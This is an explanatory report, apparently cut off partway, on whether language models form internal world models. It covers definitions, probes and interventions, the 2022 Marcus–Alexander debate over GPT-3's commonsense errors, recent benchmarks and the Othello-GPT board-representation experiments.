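# Do Language Models Build World Models? The Evidence, and the Comparison with What People Know of Astronomy and Other Subjects

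## What a world model is and how one would be detected

A world model is an internal representation of some part of the world that a person, animal or machine uses to predict what will happen or to answer questions. Psychologists call it a mental model. Most people, for example, have a model of their own kitchen that is good enough for finding the light switch in the dark. The idea is older than artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality and uses it to try out options before acting.

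Since about 2020, researchers have argued over whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have world models. Critics took the absurd mistakes of OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, as proof that it had none. Defenders answered that people make absurd mistakes too. To settle the argument, researchers need to say what would count as a world model inside such a program and what experiment would find one.

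### Next-token prediction

A GPT-style model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a paragraph, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

A neural network turns input into output through a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. As the network processes a sequence, each layer produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. If the network keeps track of a situation during this process, the record must be somewhere in those activations.

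Training sets the weights. A computer runs a stretch of real text through the network, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this on an enormous amount of text. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, estimates that the internet holds around ten trillion tokens. This process is called next-token prediction. Companies train the model further to turn it into a chatbot, but the dispute about world models began with what next-token prediction alone can teach.

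The training procedure rewards a good guess however the network arrives at it, so it doesn't require a world model. There is still some reason to expect one, because text is full of events and their consequences. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues that predicting such text can implicitly teach a network how situations change. Suppose a story has Anna put her keys in a drawer, leave the house, and later come home and take her keys out of the... A network that tracks where the keys are will predict "drawer", but so will one that repeats the last container in the text. This makes a world model hard to detect, because a correct prediction doesn't show which method the network used.

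### States, and a walker on three squares

The state of a situation is everything about it that matters for what can happen next. In chess, that is mostly the position of the pieces. How they got there matters mainly for a few rules, such as castling.

A world model is explicit if researchers can identify its parts inside the system and match them to parts of the world. An ordinary chess program has an explicit world model, because a programmer can find the place in memory that represents a given square and see which piece is on it. A world model is implicit if researchers attribute it to the system only because the system behaves as if it tracked the state of the world.

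Robotics and video research use the term differently. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber divided a game-playing agent into a large network that learns to predict the game and a small controller that learns to act with its help. They called the large network the world model. The company World Labs, in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), applies the term to video generators, physical simulators and robot planners, and calls it overloaded. Ha and Schmidhuber built their agent's world model on purpose and know where it is, whereas researchers studying language models are asking whether one forms without being designed, inside a network trained only to predict tokens.

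In a simple example, a walker starts on the leftmost of three squares in a row, and each token records one move (left, right or stay). Moving off either end is illegal. The strings "right" and "right, right, left" both leave the walker on the middle square, so the same continuations are legal after both. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on strings like these, with rows of two to five squares, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

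Vafa and colleagues formally describe a world model as a set of states Φ and a mapping φ from each input sequence x to a state φ(x). For the walker, Φ has three members, and φ("right") = φ("right, right, left") = middle. A system that has this world model must treat two sequences alike whenever φ(x) = φ(x′). It must also be able to treat them differently when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′). Without this second condition, a system that gave the same answer to every sequence would qualify.

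A lookup table of strings can give right answers without meeting this standard in any interesting way. Its rows for "right" and "right, right, left" list the same legal moves, but nothing in the table connects them, so changing one row leaves the other as it was. The table also grows quickly, since there are 5,741 legal strings of ten moves and more than 38 million of twenty. It has no answer for any string longer than its longest row.

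Real networks are unlikely to be pure lookup tables. A more plausible alternative to a world model is what researchers call a bag of heuristics: many narrow rules that together give mostly right answers. For example, the rule "after two rights in a row, don't predict right" is always correct on three squares. But it doesn't cover "right, stay, right", which also ends against the wall, so the network would need another rule for that sequence and more rules for longer delays between the two rights.

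### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to gather is behaviour. Researchers give the network strings that it never saw in training and count how often its prediction is legal. But legal predictions can be very easy to make. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this with a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns and may use any column that isn't full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of all board states.

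Longer tests are harder to pass by luck. If the walker has four squares, the two middle squares allow the same next moves, so a test of single moves can't distinguish them. The continuation "right, right" can, because it is legal from the second square but not from the third. This is why Vafa and colleagues compare whole continuations, both after sequences that reach the same state and after sequences that reach different ones. A big enough lookup table would still pass any test limited to the sequences it contains.

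A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to read a fact from the network's internal activations. For the walker, they would run thousands of strings through the network, record the activations after each, and train the probe to identify the square. Researchers usually keep the probe very simple, often just a weighted sum of activations, because a powerful probe might compute the square itself from traces of the moves, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

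A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe a network whose activations fall into two parts, where one part contains the world model and the later layers read only the other. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found something similar in practice when they trained 24 chess models. In most of them, the board that a probe could read had no causal role in predicting the next move. A probe may also find information that was already in the network's input. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur near each other contain rough facts about countries and their capitals. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may hold the state in a form that a simple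 probe can't read.

To find out whether the network uses the information a probe finds, researchers intervene by changing the activations, then check whether the output changes as the supposed world model predicts. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Alec Radford and others trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One activation in it tracked whether the review was favourable. Fixing that activation at one made the network produce positive text, and fixing it at zero made it produce negative text. In the walker example, researchers would shift the activations after "right" from the pattern for the middle square to the pattern for the rightmost. If the network uses the walker's square to predict the next move, the probability of another "right" should drop sharply.

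Interventions are the best of these tools for finding an explicit world model, but a clumsy edit can spoil the output simply by damaging the network. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires that an edit leave unrelated information intact. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) controls for this problem by comparing the damage from erasing the part of the activations that its probe reads with the damage from erasing a random part of the same size. A network can also hold copies of the same information elsewhere, so an edit may have no effect only because it missed some of them. Matsutani and colleagues therefore retrain the probe after each erasure and erase again.

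The remaining option is to teach the network something new. If it is told that the answer after "right" is red, and that the colour depends only on where the walker stands, a network that works from squares will also answer red after "right, right, left", which ends on the same square. The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues measures whether the rules a network tends to adopt from a few examples are about states. On a row of five squares, every type of network they trained gave a legal move as its top prediction every time. But the networks did less well when scored on whether they treated strings that end on the same square alike, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer, the design behind GPT, scored only 0.48, and the LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78.

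A gap between prediction and transfer doesn't prove that the state is missing. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave language models long random walks over a grid of unrelated words. The models' activations reflected the grid's layout, but the models struggled with a simple new task about the same grid. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" for a task if researchers can read it but the model doesn't use it for that task. A network might use its state for the task it was trained on but not for a new one.

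### How much a definition asks for

There is no agreed definition of a world model, and the published definitions lead to different answers about whether language models have one. Dubois's is the broadest. He defines the state as the sequence of tokens so far and the only action as adding another token, so every language model is a world model. This definition is consistent, but it doesn't help answer the question here. For example, it treats "right" and "right, right, left" as different states because they are different strings, even though they amount to the same move.

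In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed stricter criteria. They require that a simple function be able to recover a simplified description of the world, such as a floor plan of a room, from the network's activations. They then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could recover it directly from the input, and "emergent" if no such function could recover it from the output either, so that the task didn't force the network to represent it. It is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. They also allow for "local" world models, which operate only on some inputs, and speculate that general-purpose systems will have no more than these.

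Under this definition, a system needs more than correct behaviour to have a world model. A lookup table that gives the right tic-tac-toe board for every sequence of moves does not have one. The 2024 definition by Vafa and colleagues, however, depends only on which sequences a system accepts, so a table that covered every possible game would meet it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, sets a different and stricter standard in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He requires "persistent, stable, updatable" representations of the things in some part of the world. He accepts that these can be incomplete and partly wrong, but insists that they be stable. In his view, a system that gives a man one nationality today and another tomorrow has no proper model of the man.

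The proposal by Li and colleagues also doesn't require the network to work out what would happen if something changed. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, thinks this ability matters for human understanding, and she borrows a four-level scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. The lowest level is a lookup table of stored answers. The second is a map of the solar system, which can show which planet is nearest the Sun. The third is an orrery, a model with moving parts, which can show where the planets will be later. The highest is a simulator, which can also show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. A researcher who finds a map inside a language model and a critic who denies that the model contains a simulator may therefore both be right.

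### An inaccurate model or none

In an online discussion of GPT-3, Simon McGregor distinguished the claim that its world model is inaccurate from the claim that it has no world model. He thought the model was certainly inaccurate, since all real agents, including people, are fallible and can act competently without a perfect model. He was much more doubtful that GPT-3 had no model at all.

Most of the dispute depends on this distinction because the evidence that started it was a collection of wrong answers. A wrong answer shows directly that something is inaccurate. To conclude that the system has no world model, a critic must also assume that no system with one would make that kind of mistake. Comparisons with human error challenge this assumption.

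Comparing a network's errors across different routes to the same state can distinguish a flawed world model from a bag of heuristics, at least in clean cases, while counting errors can't. In the walker example, suppose a network behaves as if the row had four squares when it has three. It will wrongly allow "right" at the wall after every string that ends there, since its mistake is about the square. A network with only a bag of heuristics might allow "right" after "right, stay, right" and forbid it after "right, right", although the walker is in the same place. Li and colleagues warn that many networks may use a world model and miscellaneous heuristics together, and we may have to say that those networks partly have a world model.

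## The dispute over GPT-3 between Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander

The best-known argument about whether GPT-3's mistakes show that it lacks a world model took place in June 2022, in a series of posts by Marcus and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. They argued over questions that Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had asked GPT-3 two years earlier.

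### The tests of August 2020

When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, it let journalists try the program but put off repeated requests from Marcus and Davis. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran their tests. Most of the tests gave GPT-3 the beginning of a short everyday story to continue. Marcus and Davis (2020) described six of GPT-3's failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review.

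In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 added, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host saw the door in half and remove the top half. In a third, a defence lawyer's suit trousers are stained, but the lawyer has a clean, expensive French bathing suit. GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court.

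Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 predicted the drinker's death because it had learned which words follow which, and a phrase like "You are now dead" often follows sentences about someone who can't smell a drink and drinks it anyway. A person would reason about the two juices and conclude that the mixture is harmless. Marcus and Davis inferred that GPT-3 had learned about text and not about the world, and they compared its output to a massive cut-and-paste job.

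GPT-3 also answered the juice question correctly when it had to choose between calling the mixture safe and calling it dangerous. Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote that an optimist would say GPT-3 had the knowledge and was confused by the wording. They answered that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3's advice about what is safe to drink, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-3 had any information about grape juice. The correct answer doesn't settle it either, because a random guess between two options would be right half the time.

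*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) gives the full record of 157 tests. Marcus and Davis ran most examples twice, once with GPT-3 always picking its most probable continuation and once with some randomness. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. But they had designed the examples to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones the game handled well without recording how many. They called their totals "essentially meaningless". The tests show that GPT-3 failed some easy questions, which nobody disputes, but not how often it would fail ordinary ones.

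### The same questions two years later

The 2022 exchange began with Alexander's complaint that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, mixed up the parts of his requests. He predicted that a slightly better model would fix most of this. A reader called Vitor disagreed because he thought the problem was the lack of "an actual internal world model", and the two made a bet.

In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) explained his confidence by giving Marcus's old prompts to the newest version of GPT-3. He judged that it got between five and seven right out of nine prompts that its predecessor, GPT-2, had failed. He gave it four and a half out of six on the prompts from MIT Technology Review. In the new answers, the thirsty drinker took a sip to find out whether grape juice spoils the taste of cranberry juice, and the host took the legs off the table. Alexander thought he saw a cycle in which someone shows that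 a model fails at a task and says the task needs real intelligence, a bigger model of the same kind does the task a year or two later, and the critics find a harder task.

He also disputed some of Marcus's marking. GPT-2 had continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and Marcus counted this as an error because people in Trenton, New Jersey, mostly speak English. But hardly anyone from New Jersey would say in English that they speak fluent English. When Alexander asked instead for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered English. This is a serious problem for the whole method of testing models by having them complete text, because for a next-token predictor, the most likely continuation of a strange story may be another strange sentence.

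Surge AI's *Humans vs Gary Marcus* tested how people continue the same texts. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI developers, gave the story of the lawyer to 15 of its workers, and six of them put the lawyer in the bathing suit. Their answers read as jokes (in one, the hope was that the outfit would distract the jury from the evidence). The test was small and informal, but these workers presumably knew what lawyers wear, so even a few such answers show that the prompt is a poor measure of that knowledge.

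In March, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) had raised the suspicion that GPT-3 had progressed because OpenAI corrected the famous failures one at a time. Alexander paired each GPT-2 question with a similar new one and found no sign of this, but outsiders couldn't rule it out because the training data were secret.

Davis and Marcus then reran their whole set of examples in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) and counted 40 successes in 80, or 50%, against 45% in 2020. They pointed out that Alexander had used only questions that an earlier model had failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. GPT-3 had got worse on some questions. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, it correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

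This was a fair criticism, though their own marking was strict. In one story, a diner has cold soup and no spoon, and GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for a spoon or, failing that, a fork. Davis and Marcus marked the answer as a failure because of the fork. They did agree that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers.

Some of their questions were much better tests of a world model than the bathing suit question. In one, an astronaut on the Moon looks towards the Earth while people on Earth see a solar eclipse. GPT-3 wrote that she sees a black disk where the Sun should be, which is the view from Earth. She would actually see a nearly full Earth with the Moon's shadow on it. To answer correctly, a system has to place the Sun, Moon and Earth in a line and then change its viewpoint, and repeating a stock phrase about eclipses gives the wrong answer.

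### Marcus's argument, step by step

Marcus replied to Alexander the next day. In *What does it mean when an AI fails* (Marcus, 2022), he accepted that GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2 but denied that the improvement touched the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". He never set out his argument as a list, but it goes roughly like this:

1. GPT-3 gives absurd continuations of ordinary situations, and it does so across physical, social and biological questions.
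2. A system that used a model of the world to work out what happens next would not make mistakes like these.
3. So GPT-3 probably has no such model and relies on patterns in how people use words.
4. A bigger model trained on more text has more of these patterns. It will get any given question right more often, but it still has no model of the world.
5. So bigger models of the same kind will keep failing in new places, and reliable reasoning probably needs a different design.

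The argument depends mostly on step 2. Step 4 explains why Marcus was unmoved when GPT-3 passed his old tests. It also makes his position hard to refute by testing, since he can attribute any success to more word patterns and any failure to the lack of a world model.

In May 2022, in *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*, Marcus cited better evidence than the absurd stories. Yasaman Razeghi and Sameer Singh had found that the accuracy of models like GPT-3 on arithmetic depended heavily on how closely a sum resembled examples in the training data. Someone who has learned the rule for addition shouldn't find familiar numbers much easier than unfamiliar ones of the same length. The result therefore suggests that the models relied on remembered examples and not just a faulty rule, though it covers only arithmetic.

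Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically the same design as GPT-3 with more data.

### Alexander's reply: people have messy models too

Alexander declined the bet because he agreed they would find plenty of failures. He thought the failures didn't support the conclusion, and he answered step 2 by arguing that people don't have world models in the clean sense either. He compared world models to utility functions, which economists use to describe a person's preferences as consistent numbers. People have no such numbers in their heads, only "complicated messy thought patterns" that come close to the ideal when they work well. Alexander thought the same was true of world models, and that GPT-3's patterns might be an early, weaker version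 of ours.

Alexander replied that people fail such tests too, so failing them doesn't show that a language model lacks a world model. This report calls that the argument from human error. Alexander asked a five-year-old he knew Marcus's questions, and the child scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He wrote that five-year-olds aren't missing a part of the brain, and asked whether this child had a world model.

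A test of one child on so few questions can't show that GPT-3 reasoned about as well as a five-year-old. The scores are consistent with a set of 15 questions, the nine from GPT-2 and the six from GPT-3, of which the child got 11 right and GPT-3 got nine and a half. That would make the gap one and a half questions.

Still, one child who has a world model and makes such mistakes would be enough to refute the claim that no system with a world model makes them. But the argument lacks a comparison of the mistakes themselves, and similar totals can include very different errors. A child who doesn't know what hydrochloric acid is, for example, might still know where her keys are.

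Alexander also wrote that most adults make or overlook GPT-like mistakes unless they focus. He cited an essay by Sarah Constantin, who argued that people often read and write without following the sense. He added that people accept absurd events in dreams. In one of his own dreams, his bride failed to appear, so he married a friend to avoid disappointing the guests.

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do under the conditions of one test. A tired reader who misses an absurdity will usually see it if someone points it out. The nearest equivalent for GPT-3 was asking a clearer question, which sometimes corrected the answer, as with Trenton, and sometimes didn't. So the comparison with inattentive adults is a reason to doubt step 2, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 had a competence that the prompts failed to bring out.

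Alexander also mentioned a famous question about a woman named Linda, whom many people judge more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Unlike the dream example, this error is well established, but it concerns probability, not what happens when someone saws a door in half.

Alexander's weakest source, an anonymous post on the forum 4chan, has no value as evidence. Its writer claimed to have studied prisoners and found that people with low IQ scores can't answer hypothetical questions. Alexander admitted that he couldn't confirm who the writer was, though he thought the post matched some of his own experience testing patients.

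In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria put simple logic problems to peasants in Uzbekistan, most of whom had little or no schooling. He told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander concluded that people acquire the ability to solve abstract problems from a culture that practises abstract thought, and that they build it on something more like pattern-matching.

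The interviews can also be read as showing that the man refused to accept the premise, not that he couldn't reason with it. When Luria pressed him, he explained that he would believe an old man who had seen a white bear there and told him about it, which is a sensible rule about testimony. Another peasant was told that there are no camels in Germany and that the city of B is in Germany. When asked whether B had camels, he said that if B was a village there was probably no room for them. He ignored the words of the problem and reasoned from what he knew about villages. Marcus made almost the opposite complaint about GPT-3, that its output followed the words without regard to the world. So the interviews are good evidence that people can fail a formal test for reasons unrelated to their world models, but they give little support to the idea that people make GPT-3's kind of mistake.

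The rest of Alexander's reply concerned scale. GPT-2 had about a billion weights and did badly, and GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many and did better. He said the human brain might have the equivalent of 100 trillion, though he called that the irresponsible answer. He argued that if systems improve as they grow and are still a thousand times smaller than a brain, their failures don't show that the design can't reach human reasoning. He also pointed out that the step from chimpanzees to humans took only about five million years, which seemed to him enough time to evolve a larger brain but not a new kind.

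This is a good answer to anyone who treats GPT-3's failures as decisive, but two or three data points showing improvement don't show where the improvement will stop. Alexander himself was close to 50% confident that world-modelling emerges from enough pattern-matching. He added that language models might become powerful or dangerous even if they never think as people do.

### Marcus's rejoinder

Marcus began his second answer, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift* (Marcus, 2022), by objecting that he had never said GPT's failures proved anything. He saw them as evidence that researchers should consider alternatives, after a very expensive trial of the idea that scale is enough. He also listed many other doubters and quoted the conclusion of BIG-bench, a new study of language models with 442 authors, that some abilities would need "new approaches, rather than scale alone".

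He addressed Luria's peasants in a footnote, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, should aim to do better than people where they are weak. Human errors would matter if the goal were to copy people exactly. People are bad at arithmetic, for example, but that is no reason to praise an AGI for making arithmetic mistakes.

That's a good point about what engineers should build, but it doesn't answer Alexander, who had used human errors to ask whether errors show that a world model is missing. The goal of AI research has no bearing on that question. Marcus came closer to it at the end of the footnote, where he allowed that particular kinds of error might show whether a system is a good model of human thinking. He had worked on this for his dissertation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, but he put off discussing it.

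Pinker also joined the dispute. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, he admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such a large network could do. But he thought that extending a text was different from what people mainly use language for, which is to express and understand intentions.

### How the predictions have fared

Alexander ended his reply with five forecasts. The fourth uses the word "neurosymbolic", which describes systems that combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules, the design Marcus favours.

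| Alexander's forecast, June 2022 | His probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model that is significantly better than the best of 2022, by Marcus's admission | 97% | True in substance, and Marcus had expected it too |
| Before 2030, a language model with few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps one that beats a ten-year-old | 66% | Close for text, still open |
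| The first widely accepted AGI will descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| It will do so without a further shift towards deliberately added neurosymbolic systems | 66% | Open; Marcus took the other side |
| It will do so without any further paradigm shift beyond the bare minimum | 40% | Open; Marcus took the other side |

Marcus and Alexander both thought AI would probably need a paradigm shift. Marcus put the chance at 90%, while Alexander's last forecast implied 60%. They differed more over whether AI would need symbol manipulation. Marcus put the chance of that at 80% and compared it with 34% for Alexander. The 34% is probably too high, since it includes Alexander's 10% chance that AGI won't descend from deep learning.

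The GPT-4 bet would not have settled the dispute, because both men expected Marcus to find failures. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did still make mistakes of this kind. Alexander's bet with Vitor was more informative, because they had expected different results. In 2025 Alexander declared that he had won it, after a newer OpenAI model drew the kind of scene that DALL-E had got wrong. Marcus objected that this bet was with someone else, and that his own claim was that scaling alone would not fix false statements and bad reasoning.

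*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, provides the best recent evidence on questions that are easy for people. It contains 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The researchers built each group from a question that needed no special knowledge, was easy to explain, and would make a leading model look absurd if it answered wrongly. They used the question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Like Marcus and Davis, they looked for failures, but they documented the search and tested 18 models repeatedly.

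The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants of a question. Part of this drop would occur even if errors were random, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. All five models solved every group of questions when one success in several tries was enough, so they were able to do the tasks they sometimes failed.

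Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models. Typical questions ask how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The categories closest to Marcus's stories, causal reasoning and commonsense physics, make up only 24 of the 544 questions, so the exam is a weak test of the reasoning he and Alexander argued about. Its results also go out of date quickly. Google's launch post, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon to test LLM reliability*, reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam within six months.

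Marcus said in 2022 that he might find fewer "absolute howlers" in GPT-4, but he expected the unreliability to remain. He was right on both counts, but the unreliability is now much smaller, and it doesn't fit his explanation well. A system that is usually right and sometimes slips looks more like it has an imperfect method than no method, although a large bag of heuristics could produce the same scores.

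It is also hard to say who is winning on paradigm shifts, because the two men never agreed on a precise enough definition of one. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* credits much of the recent progress in reasoning to training in which models attempt problems with checkable answers and learn from the result. Marcus can point out that this is more than feeding a bigger network more text, and Alexander that it didn't require the built-in symbols Marcus thought most likely. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the step-by-step reasoning introduced in 2024, along with the transformer, among the landmark discoveries on the way to current models. If such a landmark counts as a paradigm shift, his 40% forecast has already failed. Otherwise, it could still come true.

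### The positions in 2025 and 2026

Marcus still holds that the field needs a different approach. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, he calls for neurosymbolic AI, world models and causal reasoning, and for more help from cognitive scientists. Instead of the bathing suit example, he now emphasizes illegal moves in chess. He also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI and is optimistic about AI progress. The bet runs to the end of 2027, at odds of ten to one.

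Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is now at least as prominent a critic. He left Meta in late 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, specifically to build world models. In January 2026 he warned that the industry's focus on language models was leading to a dead end, according to the Courant Institute's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry Is Heading Toward a “Dead End”* (2026). LeCun's alternative would learn from sights and sounds as well as words. It would predict a compressed description of what happens next, leaving out unimportant detail, whereas a language model predicts every token. His claim is about which kind of training leads to human-level intelligence, so it could be true even if today's language models have partial world models.

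Others also doubt that scale is enough, but they don't share LeCun's diagnosis. Transformer quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks the field has returned to an "age of research" after five years of scaling. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Yuan Cao, whose company Unreasonable Labs combines language models with symbolic methods, compares a language model to a net that always has some holes, no matter how tightly its makers weave it.

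Alexander extended his comparison with people in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, from February 2026. He argues that the brain also learns by predicting, though it predicts the next piece of sensory data instead of the next word. Nobody concludes from this that a person doing algebra is only predicting sensations. He thinks "next-token predictor" likewise describes how a model learned and leaves open what it learned to do. This answers a bad argument against world models, but it isn't evidence that a given model has one.

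*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses a medical example to argue that language models can build world models. A doctor notes that a bat farmer came in with a cough and then developed a fever. A weak model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To predict many such notes accurately, the argument goes, a network eventually has to represent the disease and how it develops. Marcus would reply that the network might just collect more word patterns, and a correct answer about the bat farmer would fit both accounts.

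## Othello: a board found inside a model trained on moves

In a board game, researchers can write down the complete state and check whether a network represents it, which nobody can do for a patient like the bat farmer. The state is a short list of which piece is on which square, and an ordinary program can work it out after every move. The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Othello.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then switch colour.

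A written record of an Othello game lists only the squares the players chose, such as C5, C4, D3. It doesn't show the board, state the rules or give the colour of each disc, which may change several times after a player places it. If a network trained on such records represents the board internally, it must have inferred the board from the order of the moves.

### Training on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network, called Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello. The team included Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who proposed the 2025 criteria for a world model. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four centre squares are filled at the start. The network began with random weights, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to B4.

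The team trained one version of the network on about 140,000 championship games between people and another on 20 million synthetic games made up of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction of the network trained on synthetic games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained one.

To check for memorization, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate on the removed games was only 0.02%. So Othello-GPT is not a lookup table of games, but this test doesn't rule out a collection of heuristics.

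The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A probe with one extra layer of its own got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got 26.2% wrong on an untrained network, whose activations also carry traces of the moves. The trained network, rather than the probe, must therefore do most of the computation needed to work out the board.

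### Editing a square

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses this board, Li and colleagues changed it. In one example, they gave the network part of a game in which E6 was white. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read E6 as black, then let the next layer run. That layer partly restored the old colour, because it also drew on activations they hadn't edited. So they repeated the edit at each layer up to the last, then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal if E6 were black.

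They did this for 1,000 positions and counted as errors both the illegal moves among the top predictions and the legal moves missing from them. Scored against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it.

In another 1,000 cases, the edit produced a board that no legal game can reach. The network's move predictions averaged 0.06 errors per case, against 2.59 without the edit. This is the hardest result to explain without a world model, because the network can't have learned from its training games which moves follow such a board. The later layers must be working out legal moves from the squares.

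### Mine and yours

The linear probe's failure was puzzling because researchers had found many other facts in neural networks with simple weighted sums. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the failure to the labels. Instead of black or white, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for these labels was right about 99.6% of squares at the best layer. With the black and white labels, the best linear probe reached 75.0% and the more complicated probe 98.7%.

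The two descriptions contain the same information if you know whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and white otherwise. But no weighted sum of "mine" and "Black's turn" can compute the disc's colour, because "mine" has to count towards black on Black's turn and against it on White's. Both players follow the same rule for trapping discs, so a network that uses "mine" and "yours" needs to learn the rule only once, instead of separately for each colour.

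The new description also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues turned a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with about 2.7 when they made no edit.

A researcher who had tried only the linear probe for black and white would have wrongly concluded that Othello-GPT had no accurate representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that computes gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. This encoding is natural given Newton's formula, which uses the squared distance, but it would seem awkward to someone looking for the distance itself. In Othello, there were only a few sensible ways to describe the board.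 A failed search for a world model in a network trained on English is much weaker evidence that the network lacks one, because there are many more ways to describe what the text is about.

### How the network computes the board

A person following a game from a list of moves would update the board after each move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers of calculation, too few to do this for a game that can last 60 moves, so it has to combine information from many moves at once.

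jylin04 (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, reported how it seems to do so. (jylin04 is the forum name of Jennifer Lin, who worked with Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager.) They looked at individual neurons, units in the network that each produce a single number. One neuron in an early layer follows a simple rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

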